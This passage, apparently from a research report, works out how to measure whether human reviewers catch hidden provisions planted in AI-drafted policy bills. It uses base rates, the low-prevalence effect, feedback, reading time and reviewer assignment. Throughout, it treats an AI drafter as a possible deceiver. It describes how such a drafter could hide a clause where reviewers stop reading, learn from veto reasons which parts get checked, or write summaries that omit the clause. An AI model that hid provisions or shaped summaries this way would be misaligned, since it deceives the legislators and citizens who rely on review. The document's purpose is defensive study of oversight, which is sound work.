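Review is cheaper if 80M is greater than 990V, which means that M must be more than about 12.4 times V. In general, review beats approving everything if:

M / V > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × (false-alarm rate / hit rate)

Here that is 99 × 0.125, or 12.4. Vetoing a draft also loses whatever was good in it, so M should be the net harm of passing the draft instead of vetoing it. The formula leaves out the reviewers' pay.

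A legislature could also veto every draft, for a total loss of 9,900V. That is smaller than the loss from review once M is more than about 446 times V.

| M / V | Approve everything | Review | Veto everything | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1,090 | 9,900 | Approve everything |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1,990 | 9,900 | Review |
| 500 | 50,000 | 10,990 | 9,900 | Veto everything |

The losses in the table are multiples of V. Review is useful over a much narrower range of M for the reviewers in the matched pair, who veto 70% of drafts with the planted line and 55% without it. If we keep the same base rate and count every veto of a clean draft as wrong, their review has the lowest expected loss only when M is between about 78 and 149 times V.

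Medical researchers use the same reasoning to decide whether a diagnostic test is worth having. In *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin start from a threshold p, the probability of disease at which a patient would be undecided about treatment. A patient who would accept at most nine needless biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%. They then calculate the net benefit of acting on the test at that threshold.

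net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

They plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the results of treating everybody and treating nobody. For policy drafts, a true positive is a stopped provision and a false positive is a wrongly vetoed draft. With 80 stopped provisions and 990 wrongly vetoed drafts among 10,000, the net benefit is zero at a threshold p of about 7.5%, which corresponds to the ratio of 12.4. Review therefore does better than approving everything for a legislator who would veto a draft with a 5% chance of containing a hidden provision, but worse for one who would want the chance to be at least 20%.

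### Whose costs?

Patients have different thresholds because they feel differently about biopsies and cancer, but they agree that cancer is harmful, whereas reviewers of policy drafts may not agree that a hidden provision is. A tenants' union might say that missing the line about fees is 100 times as bad as losing a good deposit bill. A landlords' association that likes the line would set M at zero or below, and would not accept any false-alarm rate, however low, to keep the line out. V is disputed as well, because people who oppose deposit rules see no loss when reviewers block them.

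Combining hits and false alarms into one weighted score requires choosing a ratio. Compared with approving everything, the reviewers with the 80% hit rate save 7,010V per 10,000 drafts at a ratio of 100 and lose 590V at a ratio of 5. Either figure would look like a finding about the reviewers, but the difference comes entirely from the assumed ratio. It is better to publish the break-even ratio of 12.4, along with the hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate behind it, so that the tenants' union and the landlords' association can compare it with their own ratios.

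The break-even ratio depends partly on who decides which vetoes were wrong. The second scorer from the first example thought 25 of the 100 planted provisions were harmless. By that standard, reviewers stop 65 harmful provisions per 10,000 drafts and wrongly veto 1,005 drafts, which gives a ratio of 15.5. The two scorers' ratios are still much closer to each other than 5 is to 100.

### Safeguard or obstruction?

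It can be reasonable to tolerate frequent vetoes. A veto usually leaves the existing law in place, and an AI drafter can produce another version within minutes, so V may be small. A provision that reviewers miss may stay in force for years. If missing a provision is hundreds of times as bad as another round of drafting, a review that wrongly vetoes one draft in ten is a sensible precaution. Frequent vetoes of unclear drafts might also teach drafters to write clearly.

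On the opposite view, institutions don't tolerate obstruction for long. Mahmud expects engineers to start ignoring an AI reviewer that raises too many false alarms, though the study didn't test this. Legislatures have found ways around vetoes. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and void everything it had passed. Deputies avoided this by forming confederations, under which parliament decided by majority, and the constitution of 1791 abolished the veto. In the US Senate, majorities have put large parts of their programmes into reconciliation bills to get past a blocking minority.

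Bypassing reviewers also weakens the protection that justified their vetoes. If an institution lets a fifth of its drafts skip review, reviewers who catch 80% of the planted provisions in the drafts they see will catch only 64% of all planted provisions. The figure could be lower if the institution exempts its most urgent drafts, because a drafter with something to hide would have a reason to make its drafts look urgent.

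Which view is right depends partly on how easily a drafter can answer an objection. Experimenters can test this by giving the drafter the reviewers' reasons and one chance to revise, then showing the new draft to the same people. If most of the 12 who couldn't follow the deposit bill approve a clearer version, their vetoes added one round of drafting. But a dishonest drafter would also learn from the reasons which parts of the text reviewers check.

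## How does the rate of planted provisions change what the scores mean?

When a reviewer flags a draft, a legislature will want to know how likely the draft is to contain a hidden provision. This likelihood is the flag's predictive value, measured as the share of flagged drafts that contain a planted provision, and it depends heavily on the base rate. The hit rate is a different measure, the share of drafts with a planted provision that reviewers flag.

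### From hit rate to predictive value

The reviewers in the first example flag 80% of the drafts with a planted provision and 10% of the rest. The table shows what happens if they review 10,000 drafts at different base rates.

| Base rate | Drafts with a planted provision | Correct flags | False flags | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
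| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. Their flags become less reliable because unplanted drafts increasingly outnumber planted ones. Reviewers flag 10% of the unplanted drafts, so these mistaken flags make up a growing share of the total.

The general formula for predictive value is Bayes' rule. The share of all drafts that contain a planted provision and get flagged is the base rate times the hit rate. The share that contain none but get flagged is (1 − base rate) times the false-alarm rate. The predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of the two.

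predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) / [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

At a base rate of 1%:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 / 0.107 ≈ 7.5%

A flag multiplies the odds that a draft contains a planted provision by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 8 for these reviewers. At a base rate of 1%, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99. For a flag to be right half the time, the multiplier would have to be 99. With the same hit rate, reviewers would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, which would raise their d′ from 2.12 to about 3.25.

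If a second reviewer independently flags the same draft, the odds that it contains a planted provision rise to 64 to 99, and the predictive value is 39%. But two people will often wrongly flag the same innocent clause, so the true figure is probably lower.

Flags with a low predictive value can still help decide which drafts to read closely. At a base rate of 1%, the 1,070 flagged drafts contain 80 of the 100 planted provisions, so a legislature whose lawyers have time to read only a tenth of its drafts closely should start with those. In a ratification experiment, though, a veto is final, so nobody rereads the flagged drafts to catch false alarms.

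The predictive value also depends on the reference standard. The second scorer considered a quarter of the planted provisions harmless, and by that standard only 65 of the 1,070 flags, or about 6%, are right.

### Rare targets and missed targets

People tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The table does not account for this, because it treats reviewers' behavior as the same at every base rate. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known demonstration, a simulated baggage search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies also found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

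The misses at low prevalence come mainly from a higher criterion, which makes both hits and false alarms rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, a very large effect. The average change in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

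The true shift in the criterion may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, because the others lacked the data they needed.

Objecting less when planted provisions are rare isn't necessarily a mistake. When 1% of drafts contain one, somebody who approves every draft unread gives the right verdict 99% of the time, while the reviewers with 80% hits and 10% false alarms are right only 90% of the time. A reviewer with the same d′ who maximized correct verdicts would object so rarely that she caught only 13 or 14 of every 100 planted provisions. Paying reviewers by their share of correct verdicts would therefore reward them for approving nearly everything, however much harm a missed provision does.

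### Phishing emails

Studies of email are closer to policy review than X-ray screening is, because people have to judge a text that somebody may have written to deceive them. In *Hacking The Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had participants do simulated clerical work that involved 300 emails with sensitive personal information. Cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, or about 3, 15 or 60 attacks per person. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount across the range.

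Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", because a better automatic filter makes people worse at catching whatever gets through. The same could happen if a legislature used software to screen drafts before people reviewed them. But people can miss a larger share of the hidden provisions and still let fewer through. Suppose screening cuts the base rate from 10% to 1%, and the reviewers' hit rate drops from 80% to 60%. Out of 10,000 drafts, they would miss 40 planted provisions instead of 200.

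The email result may not be reliable. Wei (2023) tried to replicate it in a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, using real emails and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails each participant saw, and the groups didn't differ significantly in misses, criterion or sensitivity. There could still have been an effect, because participants in the 1% group had very few chances to miss a phishing email, which makes their miss rates noisy. Still, with one positive study and one failed replication, we shouldn't assume that the effect in X-rays carries over to text at full strength.

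### When unethical proposals became rare

In the closest published study to a ratification experiment, people became more likely to reject proposals as bad ones became rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on how people apply a concept when examples of it become scarce. In Study 7, the last, students played members of a research ethics board and could only approve or reject each proposal.

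The team wrote 381 short proposals for experiments on people, averaging 25 words. They recruited 361 Americans online, each of whom rated 76 proposals on a seven-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" allowed. Proposals with an average above 6 counted as ethical, those above 4 and up to 6 as ambiguous, and the rest as unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching, present it as a remedy for itching, and record their reactions. From each category, the team kept the proposals whose ratings varied least, 273 in all.

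84 Harvard students each judged 240 proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the others, it was a third for the first 96 proposals, then fell in steps to 25%, 16.6% and 8.3%. It was about 4% for the last 72, which works out to about three unethical proposals. All the students knew that the mix might vary.

Students who saw fewer and fewer unethical proposals rejected ambiguous ones more often in the last 48 verdicts than in the first 48, while students who saw a steady mix rejected them about as often in both. The difference between the groups was much too large to attribute to chance.

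Levari and colleagues showed that students judged similar proposals differently once the mix of proposals had changed. They didn't have to decide whether the study of the itchy plant was ethical to show this. A ratification experiment could use the same comparison when people can't agree on whether a clause is harmful.

In the simpler experiments, people judged whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people called more of the purplish dots blue. This happened even when the experimenters told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they instructed and paid people to be consistent. Telling reviewers of policy drafts to keep their standards fixed may therefore not be enough.

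Study 7 doesn't show how people treat disputed cases, because the team kept the proposals on which raters agreed most. Its ambiguous proposals are ones that most people rated near the middle of the scale. A disputed clause can have the same average even though few people are undecided. The line about fees would average 5 if ten people all rated it 5, or if five tenants rated it 3 and five landlords rated it 7. When hidden provisions become rare, undecided reviewers might start to object to the line, but landlords who are sure it's fine might not. A study of planted provisions would have to test both kinds of clause to find out.

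### Why feedback matters

Baggage searchers flagged items less readily as targets became rare, while Levari's students flagged them more readily. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that feedback explained the difference. In many searches for rare targets, people learn after each answer whether they were right, but Levari's participants didn't.

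Lyu and colleagues tested this with the same kind of blue and purple dots. Sixty people took part online, and the analysis covers 51 of them. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, in varying order. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, and after that only 10% did. Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more dots blue when they didn't. d′ hardly changed in either condition.

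They repeated the experiment with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded. With feedback, the result was the same. Without feedback, people who had already done the task with feedback kept the stricter standard they had just learned, and only the others broadened the category. In some comparisons d′ fell by about a quarter of a point (from 2.59 to 2.33 in one), so it isn't perfectly stable.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to correct their own behaviour using whatever information they have. For example, reviewers who catch 80% of planted provisions and object to 10% of clean drafts will make about ten misses and five false alarms over 100 drafts if half the drafts contain a provision. If only 10% do, they will make about two misses and nine false alarms. At this lower rate, a reviewer who is told about every error hears mostly about false alarms, and may start to object less. Without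 feedback, she can only notice how often she objects. That falls from 45 drafts in 100 to 17, so she may conclude that she has become too lenient.

This explanation fits the meta-analysis, where studies that gave feedback after every answer found larger shifts towards not reporting a target. But it has limits. In another study that Lyu and colleagues cite, fingerprint examiners became slower to declare a match with feedback but didn't change in either direction without it.

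### Experts and blood cells

Experienced reviewers might be less affected by the rate of planted provisions. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested a similar effect in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, where participants looked at photographs of white blood cells and had to identify blast cells, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The analysis covers 25 novices, who were given brief training, and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Blast cells made up half of the first 120 images in each condition and 20% of the next 240.

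With feedback, both groups reported fewer blast cells when the cells became rarer, though the experts' criterion moved less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. The experts got about 80% correct, compared with 68% for the other group, but d′ generally didn't depend on feedback or prevalence in either group. Even experts who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year shifted their criterion when they got feedback.

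Even here, the right answers were partly a matter of judgment. The three specialists who classified the 748 images all agreed on only 547 of them (73%), so participants received feedback based on a reference standard that other specialists might dispute. The three researchers point out that nobody has systematically compared how rarity affects judgments with and without a clear reference standard. That is the comparison we would most like to have for policy drafts.

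The paper also describes earlier experiments in which people who knew that targets were rare objected less even without feedback. This matters when deciding, early in a ratification experiment, what to tell reviewers about the chance that something is hidden. If they each read only one or two drafts, they can't learn the base rate from experience, so their expectations will depend almost entirely on what the experimenters tell them and what they already believed.

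### What reviewers of policy drafts find out

Legislators rarely learn whether a vote was right, and when they do, the evidence usually comes late and is open to dispute. Greene learned about the AI moratorium unusually fast, within twelve days. The effect of the line about fees might not become clear until the first tenants move out, and landlords would then deny that anything had gone wrong.

If reviewers got no feedback and had no idea how common hidden provisions are, the experiments suggest they would object somewhat more often as the provisions became rarer, or about as often as before. They would probably veto more of the doubtful drafts, as Levari's students did. But real reviewers have expectations. Most legislators have approved hundreds of texts in which they never found a hidden clause, so they may already believe such clauses are rare and therefore object less.

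Reviewers also hear more about their vetoes than about the provisions they miss. The sponsor of a vetoed bill will complain the same day, but a missed provision may never come to light. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) describes a similar imbalance in airports. A screener who stops a bag may find out what is in it, because somebody opens it, but probably never hears about a weapon that got through. If reviewers learn mainly about their needless vetoes, they will probably start to approve more drafts.

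This is an inference from studies that used images of dots, blood cells and luggage, and nobody seems to have tested it on policy drafts. Lyu and colleagues (2021) noted that delayed and incomplete feedback had not yet been tested even with simple images. In the meta-analysis, summaries of performance after a block of images had no reliable effect on the criterion, but all six estimates came from one publication.

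In a long text, reviewers have to find a planted provision before they can judge it, whereas a dot or a single blood cell is in plain view. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching X-ray images look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Reviewers who expect to find nothing may similarly stop reading before they reach the definitions. They would then miss the line about fees however suspicious they are of odd wording, and their d′ could fall.

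Experimenters could test the effect of feedback directly by randomly assigning reviewers to three groups and making planted provisions rarer as the study goes on. After each draft, one group would learn whether it contained a planted provision, one would hear nothing, and one would see how a panel of tenants and landlords had split over it. The third group's feedback would be closest to the disputed feedback that legislators get. A study meant to predict ordinary review shouldn't give most of its reviewers an immediate, certain answer after every draft, because ordinary reviewers don't get one.

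### Ten thousand reviews for a hundred

The most faithful way to study rare provisions is to make them rare in the experiment, but this takes many reviews. At a base rate of 1%, experimenters need 10,000 reviews to get 100 of drafts with a planted provision. The figures below assume that each reviewer reads 20 drafts and that the experimenters plant provisions at random.

| Base rate | Reviews needed | Reviewers needed | Reviewers who never see a planted provision |
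|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 10 | Almost none |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 12% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

A hundred planted reviews give only a rough estimate of the hit rate. If reviewers catch 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%. A study comparing two groups needs about 290 planted reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 80% and 70%. At a base rate of 1%, that means 58,000 reviews in total. Almost all of them would contain no planted provision and would only help estimate the false-alarm rate, far more precisely than anyone needs.

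### Planting more provisions and correcting for it

The usual solution is an enriched sample, in which planted provisions are much more common than in real use. A study with 100 planted and 100 unplanted reviews can estimate both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Experimenters then use Bayes' rule to calculate the predictive value from those rates and a realistic base rate. Nobody knows how often a real AI drafter would hide something, so they should report this value for a range of base rates, as the first table does.

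Bayes' rule can adjust for a different base rate, but not for any change in the reviewers' behaviour. Suppose an enriched study finds 80% hits and 10% false alarms, which gives a criterion of 0.22. In real use, at a base rate of 1%, the criterion might rise or fall by half a point while d′ stays at 2.12.

| Reviewers in real use | Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
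| Object less | 0.72 | 63% | 3.7% | 15% |
| Don't change | 0.22 | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Object more | −0.28 | 91% | 22% | 4.1% |

If reviewers object less in real use, they will miss 37 of every 100 planted provisions instead of 20, so the corrected study will overstate the protection they give. It will also understate how much to trust a flag. The half-point shift is only an illustration, because no study has measured the shift for policy drafts.

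Experimenters can deal with this by reporting d′ from the enriched sample along with the hit and false-alarm rates for a range of criteria, as in the table. The evidence supports carrying d′ over to settings where targets are rare more than it supports carrying over the hit rate. The average change in d′ as targets become rare is almost zero, but Caruso and colleagues estimate that the change in a future study could plausibly lie anywhere between a rise of 0.66 and a fall of 0.92 standard deviations, so d′ may not stay the same in a new task.

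### Several base rates in one study

A study can also plant provisions at several rates and measure how reviewers' behaviour changes. Getting 100 reviews of drafts with planted provisions at each of 50%, 20% and 5% takes 200 + 500 + 2,000 = 2,700 reviews, about a quarter of the 10,000 needed at 1% alone. The experimenters can then extrapolate the trend to 1%.

The extrapolated hit rate depends on the shape of the trend. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted provisions at a base rate of 50% and 65% at 5%. If the hit rate falls in a straight line with the base rate, it will be about 64% at a base rate of 1%. If it falls with the logarithm of the base rate, as accuracy did in Sawyer and Hancock's email study, it will be about 55%. The group at 20% won't settle which shape is right, because the two predictions there are 70% for the straight line and 74% for the logarithm, and the margin of error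 with 100 planted reviews is about nine points.

Previous research doesn't settle this either. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. The criterion shift grew roughly linearly with the difference in prevalence, but that result comes from visual search, and a linear change in the criterion doesn't produce a linear change in the hit rate.

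The same reviewers shouldn't work through all the base rates with feedback, because the rate in one round affects their judgments in the next. In Wolfe's 2022 study, 803 users of a medical app judged photographs of skin marks in blocks of 80, with or without feedback. Either 20% or 50% of the photographs in a block showed a melanoma. Feedback on a 20% block made users less inclined to report melanomas in the next block, and feedback on a 50% block made them more inclined. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and a longer gap between blocks didn't significantly weaken it. Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the next one. Experimenters can therefore give each base rate to different reviewers, or withhold feedback until the end.

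### Test items in routine work

Airports collect this evidence without running a separate experiment. Software inserts fictional images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the screener learns straight away that the image was a test. An office that reviews 5,000 policy drafts a year could plant a provision in one draft in 50. It would collect 100 planted reviews a year, and the other 4,900 would be work it had to do anyway.

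This also lets reviewers work under normal conditions, with their usual deadlines and distractions, and gives them some reliable feedback. It's less clear that test items make them better at finding real hidden provisions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory. Making people respond more slowly or search in pairs didn't help. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection rate, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

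Test items also raise the base rate that reviewers experience. If one real draft in 1,000 contains a hidden provision and one draft in 50 is a test, planted provisions are about 20 times as common as real ones. The hit rate is then measured at a base rate of about 2%, and could be lower if the tests stopped. The tests don't by themselves make flags on real drafts more reliable. Once the office sets aside flags on test items, about 0.8% of the remaining flags are correct, as before.

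If every test draft contains a planted provision, reviewers get feedback from the tests on hits and misses but never on false alarms, which would push them towards objecting. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. The office could include test drafts it has checked and found clean, and tell reviewers when they veto one without good reason.

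Feedback on a disputed clause would teach reviewers the office's politics. If the office tells them they should have vetoed every draft with the line about fees, reviewers who are landlords will learn to veto clauses they think are fair. It would be safer to point out only the line they overlooked and what it does, and let them decide whether to veto the draft.

A test clause in a real bill could become law if reviewers approve it, whereas an airport screener who misses a test image of a weapon puts nobody in danger. Somebody outside the drafting office would need to keep a sealed list of the test drafts and withdraw each draft as soon as the reviewers have voted. The list would have to exist before the review starts, or a drafter caught hiding a provision could claim it was only a test.

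## How much time should reviewers be given?

Reviewers can't catch a clause they never reach, so the time limit in a ratification experiment caps the hit rate. The obvious choice is to give reviewers as much time as legislators get in practice, which depends on how long bills are, how late the final text arrives and how fast people read.

### Ten hours for 1,100 pages

House members had about ten hours, all overnight, to read the final text of the bill with the AI moratorium. IHMM, a body that certifies hazardous-materials managers, put the bill's length at more than 1,100 pages. When the House Rules Committee met just after 1 a.m. on Wednesday 21 May 2025, it still lacked the manager's amendment, a package of late changes that the Speaker had promised to holdouts, as NOTUS's *Rules Committee Stumbles Toward the Finish Line* reported. Party leaders released the amendment at 9 p.m. that day,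 according to Hill Heat's *One Big Brutal Bill Act* (2025), and the committee approved the bill just before 11 p.m. The House passed it at about 7 the next morning.

U.S. House rules normally require 72 hours between the publication of a bill's text and the vote. Members enforce this by raising a point of order, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 436* (2025) waived all points of order against considering a bill and declared that the bill "shall be considered as read". When the Senate's version came back in July, the House waived points of order again, according to a page by the House Rules Committee Democrats (2025). California has a firmer rule. Since 2016, its constitution has required 72 hours of publication before a final vote, except in an emergency that the governor declares.

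We can estimate how much of the bill a member could have read in ten hours from how long Senate clerks took to read their chamber's version aloud. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate clerks complete marathon reading of 940-page ‘one big, beautiful bill’*, clerks working in shifts read all 940 pages between 11:08 p.m. and 3:03 p.m. the next day, or about 59 pages an hour. At that pace, a member could have read 590 of the House bill's 1,100 pages in ten hours, or 54%. A member who started at page 1 would have reached the moratorium, on page 278, after nearly five hours.

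The estimate for silent reading is similar. The moratorium takes up two pages and has 450 words, so at about 225 words a page, the whole bill would have roughly 250,000 words. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, cite a meta-analysis of 190 studies that puts average adult reading speeds for nonfiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. At those speeds, a reviewer would read between 42% and 73% of the bill in ten hours.

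These figures assume that the member didn't sleep, eat or attend the debate. If she had only two hours to read, she would have read 118 pages, or 11%. Under the 72-hour rule, anyone reading for eight hours a day could have finished the bill once.

On the other hand, members had had much of the text for days and could have concentrated on what was new. The moratorium had been public for at least six days, although Greene complained that members get the full text very close to the vote. But the late changes were hard to read quickly. According to News From The States, they moved up Medicaid work requirements and tightened the timeline for clean-energy tax breaks. An amendment can do this by replacing one year with another, and a reader can't understand the change without finding the provision it applies to.

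### Fifty-one seconds for a first-born child

People often use far less time than they have. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, supposedly to evaluate it before launch. The terms of service were 4,316 words long, according to IBTimes UK, and contained two planted clauses. One let NameDrop share users' data with the US National Security Agency, and the other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

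Reading the terms would have taken about 16 minutes. The students spent 51 seconds on average, enough for about 5% of the text, and half of them spent no more than 14 seconds. Ninety-three percent agreed to the terms and 98% missed the planted clauses, so at least 5% refused the terms without noticing either clause.

The 2022 study repeated the experiment with 500 adults aged 50 or over. This time the terms were 4,741 words long and required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". Participants spent an average of 81 seconds on them, and 83% accepted. The study also shows why experimenters should log reading time instead of asking about it. In an earlier survey, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies, but 78% of the study's participants agreed to NameDrop's policy without opening it.

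These participants are poor stand-ins for legislators, who have more reason to read a bill than anyone has to read the terms of a website they are testing. The study also had no version without planted clauses, so we can't tell how many of the 17% who refused the second set of terms did so because of the kidney clause. Participants chose their own reading times, so the results don't show that more time would have helped them catch more.

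### Two hours with a flawed manuscript

Peer reviewers at medical journals are closer to conscientious legislators, and they also miss most planted errors. In a trial, Godlee et al. (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial by the journal's editor, reports that nobody spotted more than five and 16% spotted none. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

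The BMJ then tried training reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers. About 600 reviewers were willing to take part. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. Some then attended a one-day workshop and others received a self-study package.

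| Major errors found, out of 9 | No training | Workshop | Self-study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper, some months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

The advantage was statistically significant on the second paper. It was smaller on the third and no longer significant after adjustment, partly because the untrained reviewers had improved.

These reviewers had enough time. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes per manuscript and untrained reviewers 109, which is not a significant difference. If the manuscripts were about 4,000 words long, untrained reviewers could have read every word nearly seven times, yet they missed about three-quarters of the major errors in the second paper. Trained reviewers found one more error in about the same time, so knowing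 what to look for matters as well as time.

Some errors are hard to see because readers have to compare two distant parts of a text to notice them. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers didn't realize that a fictitious paper's results failed to support its conclusions. The "surplus" clause in the bus bill is hard to catch for the same reason.

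### When reviewers stop looking

In most tasks, people who answer faster make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Accuracy usually rises steeply with the first extra minutes and then levels off. A few more minutes would probably have helped NameDrop's users a lot, but another hour would probably have done little for the BMJ's reviewers.

Without a limit, reviewers must decide when to stop. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of reading seems likely to be worth less than a minute spent on something else. This depends on what she expects to find, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers who rarely find anything will stop sooner. It also depends on what she has already found. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of the BMJ's reviewers recalled listing three fatal flaws in the paper with eight errors and offering to look more closely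 if the editors wanted. Scored by errors found, this reviewer got three out of eight, despite correctly judging the paper unpublishable.

Early stopping can't explain most of the misses, although Schroter and colleagues also suspected that some reviewers had stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reported that reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had found fewer errors than those who did. More than 60% of the rejecting reviewers pointed out that the randomization was biased, compared with less than 40% of the others. The others evidently hadn't found enough to condemn the paper, so they can't have stopped for that reason.

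The number of planted provisions in each draft matters in a ratification experiment, because a reviewer needs to find only one to veto the draft. The untrained reviewers found 2.13 of nine errors in the second paper, or 24%. If each error independently has a 24% chance of being spotted, a reviewer will find at least one of nine 91% of the time. The same reviewers would therefore look almost four times as good with nine planted provisions as with one. 76% of the untrained reviewers actually recommended rejecting that paper. A study of a drafter that hides a single clause should plant only one per draft.

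### A ceiling on the hit rate

Suppose a reviewer has time to read 20% of a draft and catches 60% of the planted provisions in that part. If the experimenters place provisions at random, she should catch 12% of all the planted provisions on average.

hit rate = share of the draft read × share caught of what she reads = 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%

Extra care could not raise it above 20%. She may still veto more than 12% of the drafts, but the other vetoes are unrelated to the planted provisions.

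The hit rate falls to zero if the drafter knows which 80% she will skip. That may be easy to guess, because many people start at the beginning and run out of time or interest. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, recorded how far law students scrolled through three legal complaints. In two of them, more than half the students reached what the researchers counted as the end, but in the third only about 15% did. The students may have found all they needed earlier, but a drafter would still prefer to hide a provision in the last pages.

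Reviewers can defend themselves by choosing sections at random after the drafter has finished. This restores the 12%, but reviewers can no longer concentrate on the definitions or other places where trouble is likely. Experimenters could measure how much reviewers lose by reading predictably if they place the clause at random in half of the drafts and let the drafter place it in the rest.

Several reviewers can also divide the draft between them. The table assumes they split it into fifths, any one of them can veto the draft, and each independently catches 60% of the provisions they read in full. The last column is for a provision that depends on two lines in random places, like the one in the bus bill.

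| Who reads what | Provision in one place | Provision split between two places |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, a random fifth | 12% | 2.4% |
| Five reviewers, a different fifth each | 60% | 12% |
| Ten reviewers, a different pair of fifths each | 97% | 67% |

Five specialists who each check their own section will rarely see both halves of a split provision. Assigning each pair of sections to a reviewer solves this, but it takes four times as much reading in total and produces more false alarms. If ten reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of unplanted drafts, independently of one another, together they will stop 40% of them.

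### Highlighting and summaries

AI tools might help people read faster. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 students from nine US law schools three complaints and asked questions about them. The students received AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Those with highlighting alone finished in just under 16 minutes on average, 30% faster than those without AI. Summaries alone made no difference to speed, and students with both tools were slower than those with highlighting alone.

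Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The best and worst groups were equivalent by the researchers' test, but that test only rules out differences of more than about half a standard deviation, or roughly seven percentage points. The time saved is still impressive for a tool designed to write summaries.

It's less clear that the result carries over to hidden provisions. The students could see the questions next to the text, so they knew what to look for, whereas a reviewer of the deposit bill doesn't know to look for a line about fees. The students also had no time limit. The researchers used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish (58 out of 100). This was a reasonable way to study good assistance, but it leaves out the case that matters most here, a fluent summary that omits the important clause.

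Nobody seems to have tested whether AI summaries of bills are especially likely to leave out unusual clauses. The poor accuracy figures from the 2026 House hearing don't answer this, because a summary can fail in many other ways. Experimenters could test it without reviewers by generating summaries of drafts with and without planted provisions and counting how many mention the provision's effect. If 30% of the summaries of drafts with planted provisions mention it, reviewers who read only the summary can't catch more than 30% of the provisions. When the same AI system writes both the draft and the summary, it also controls how many provisions the summaries mention.

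### Minutes per thousand words

A hit rate measured at a single time limit is hard to apply to other settings. Thirty minutes is generous for a two-page bill but very little for a budget. Dividing the time limit by the length of the text puts different settings on one scale.

| Setting | Minutes per thousand words |
|---|---|
| NameDrop's terms, undergraduates | 0.2 |
| NameDrop's terms, adults aged 50 or over | 0.3 |
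| House bill, two hours | 0.5 |
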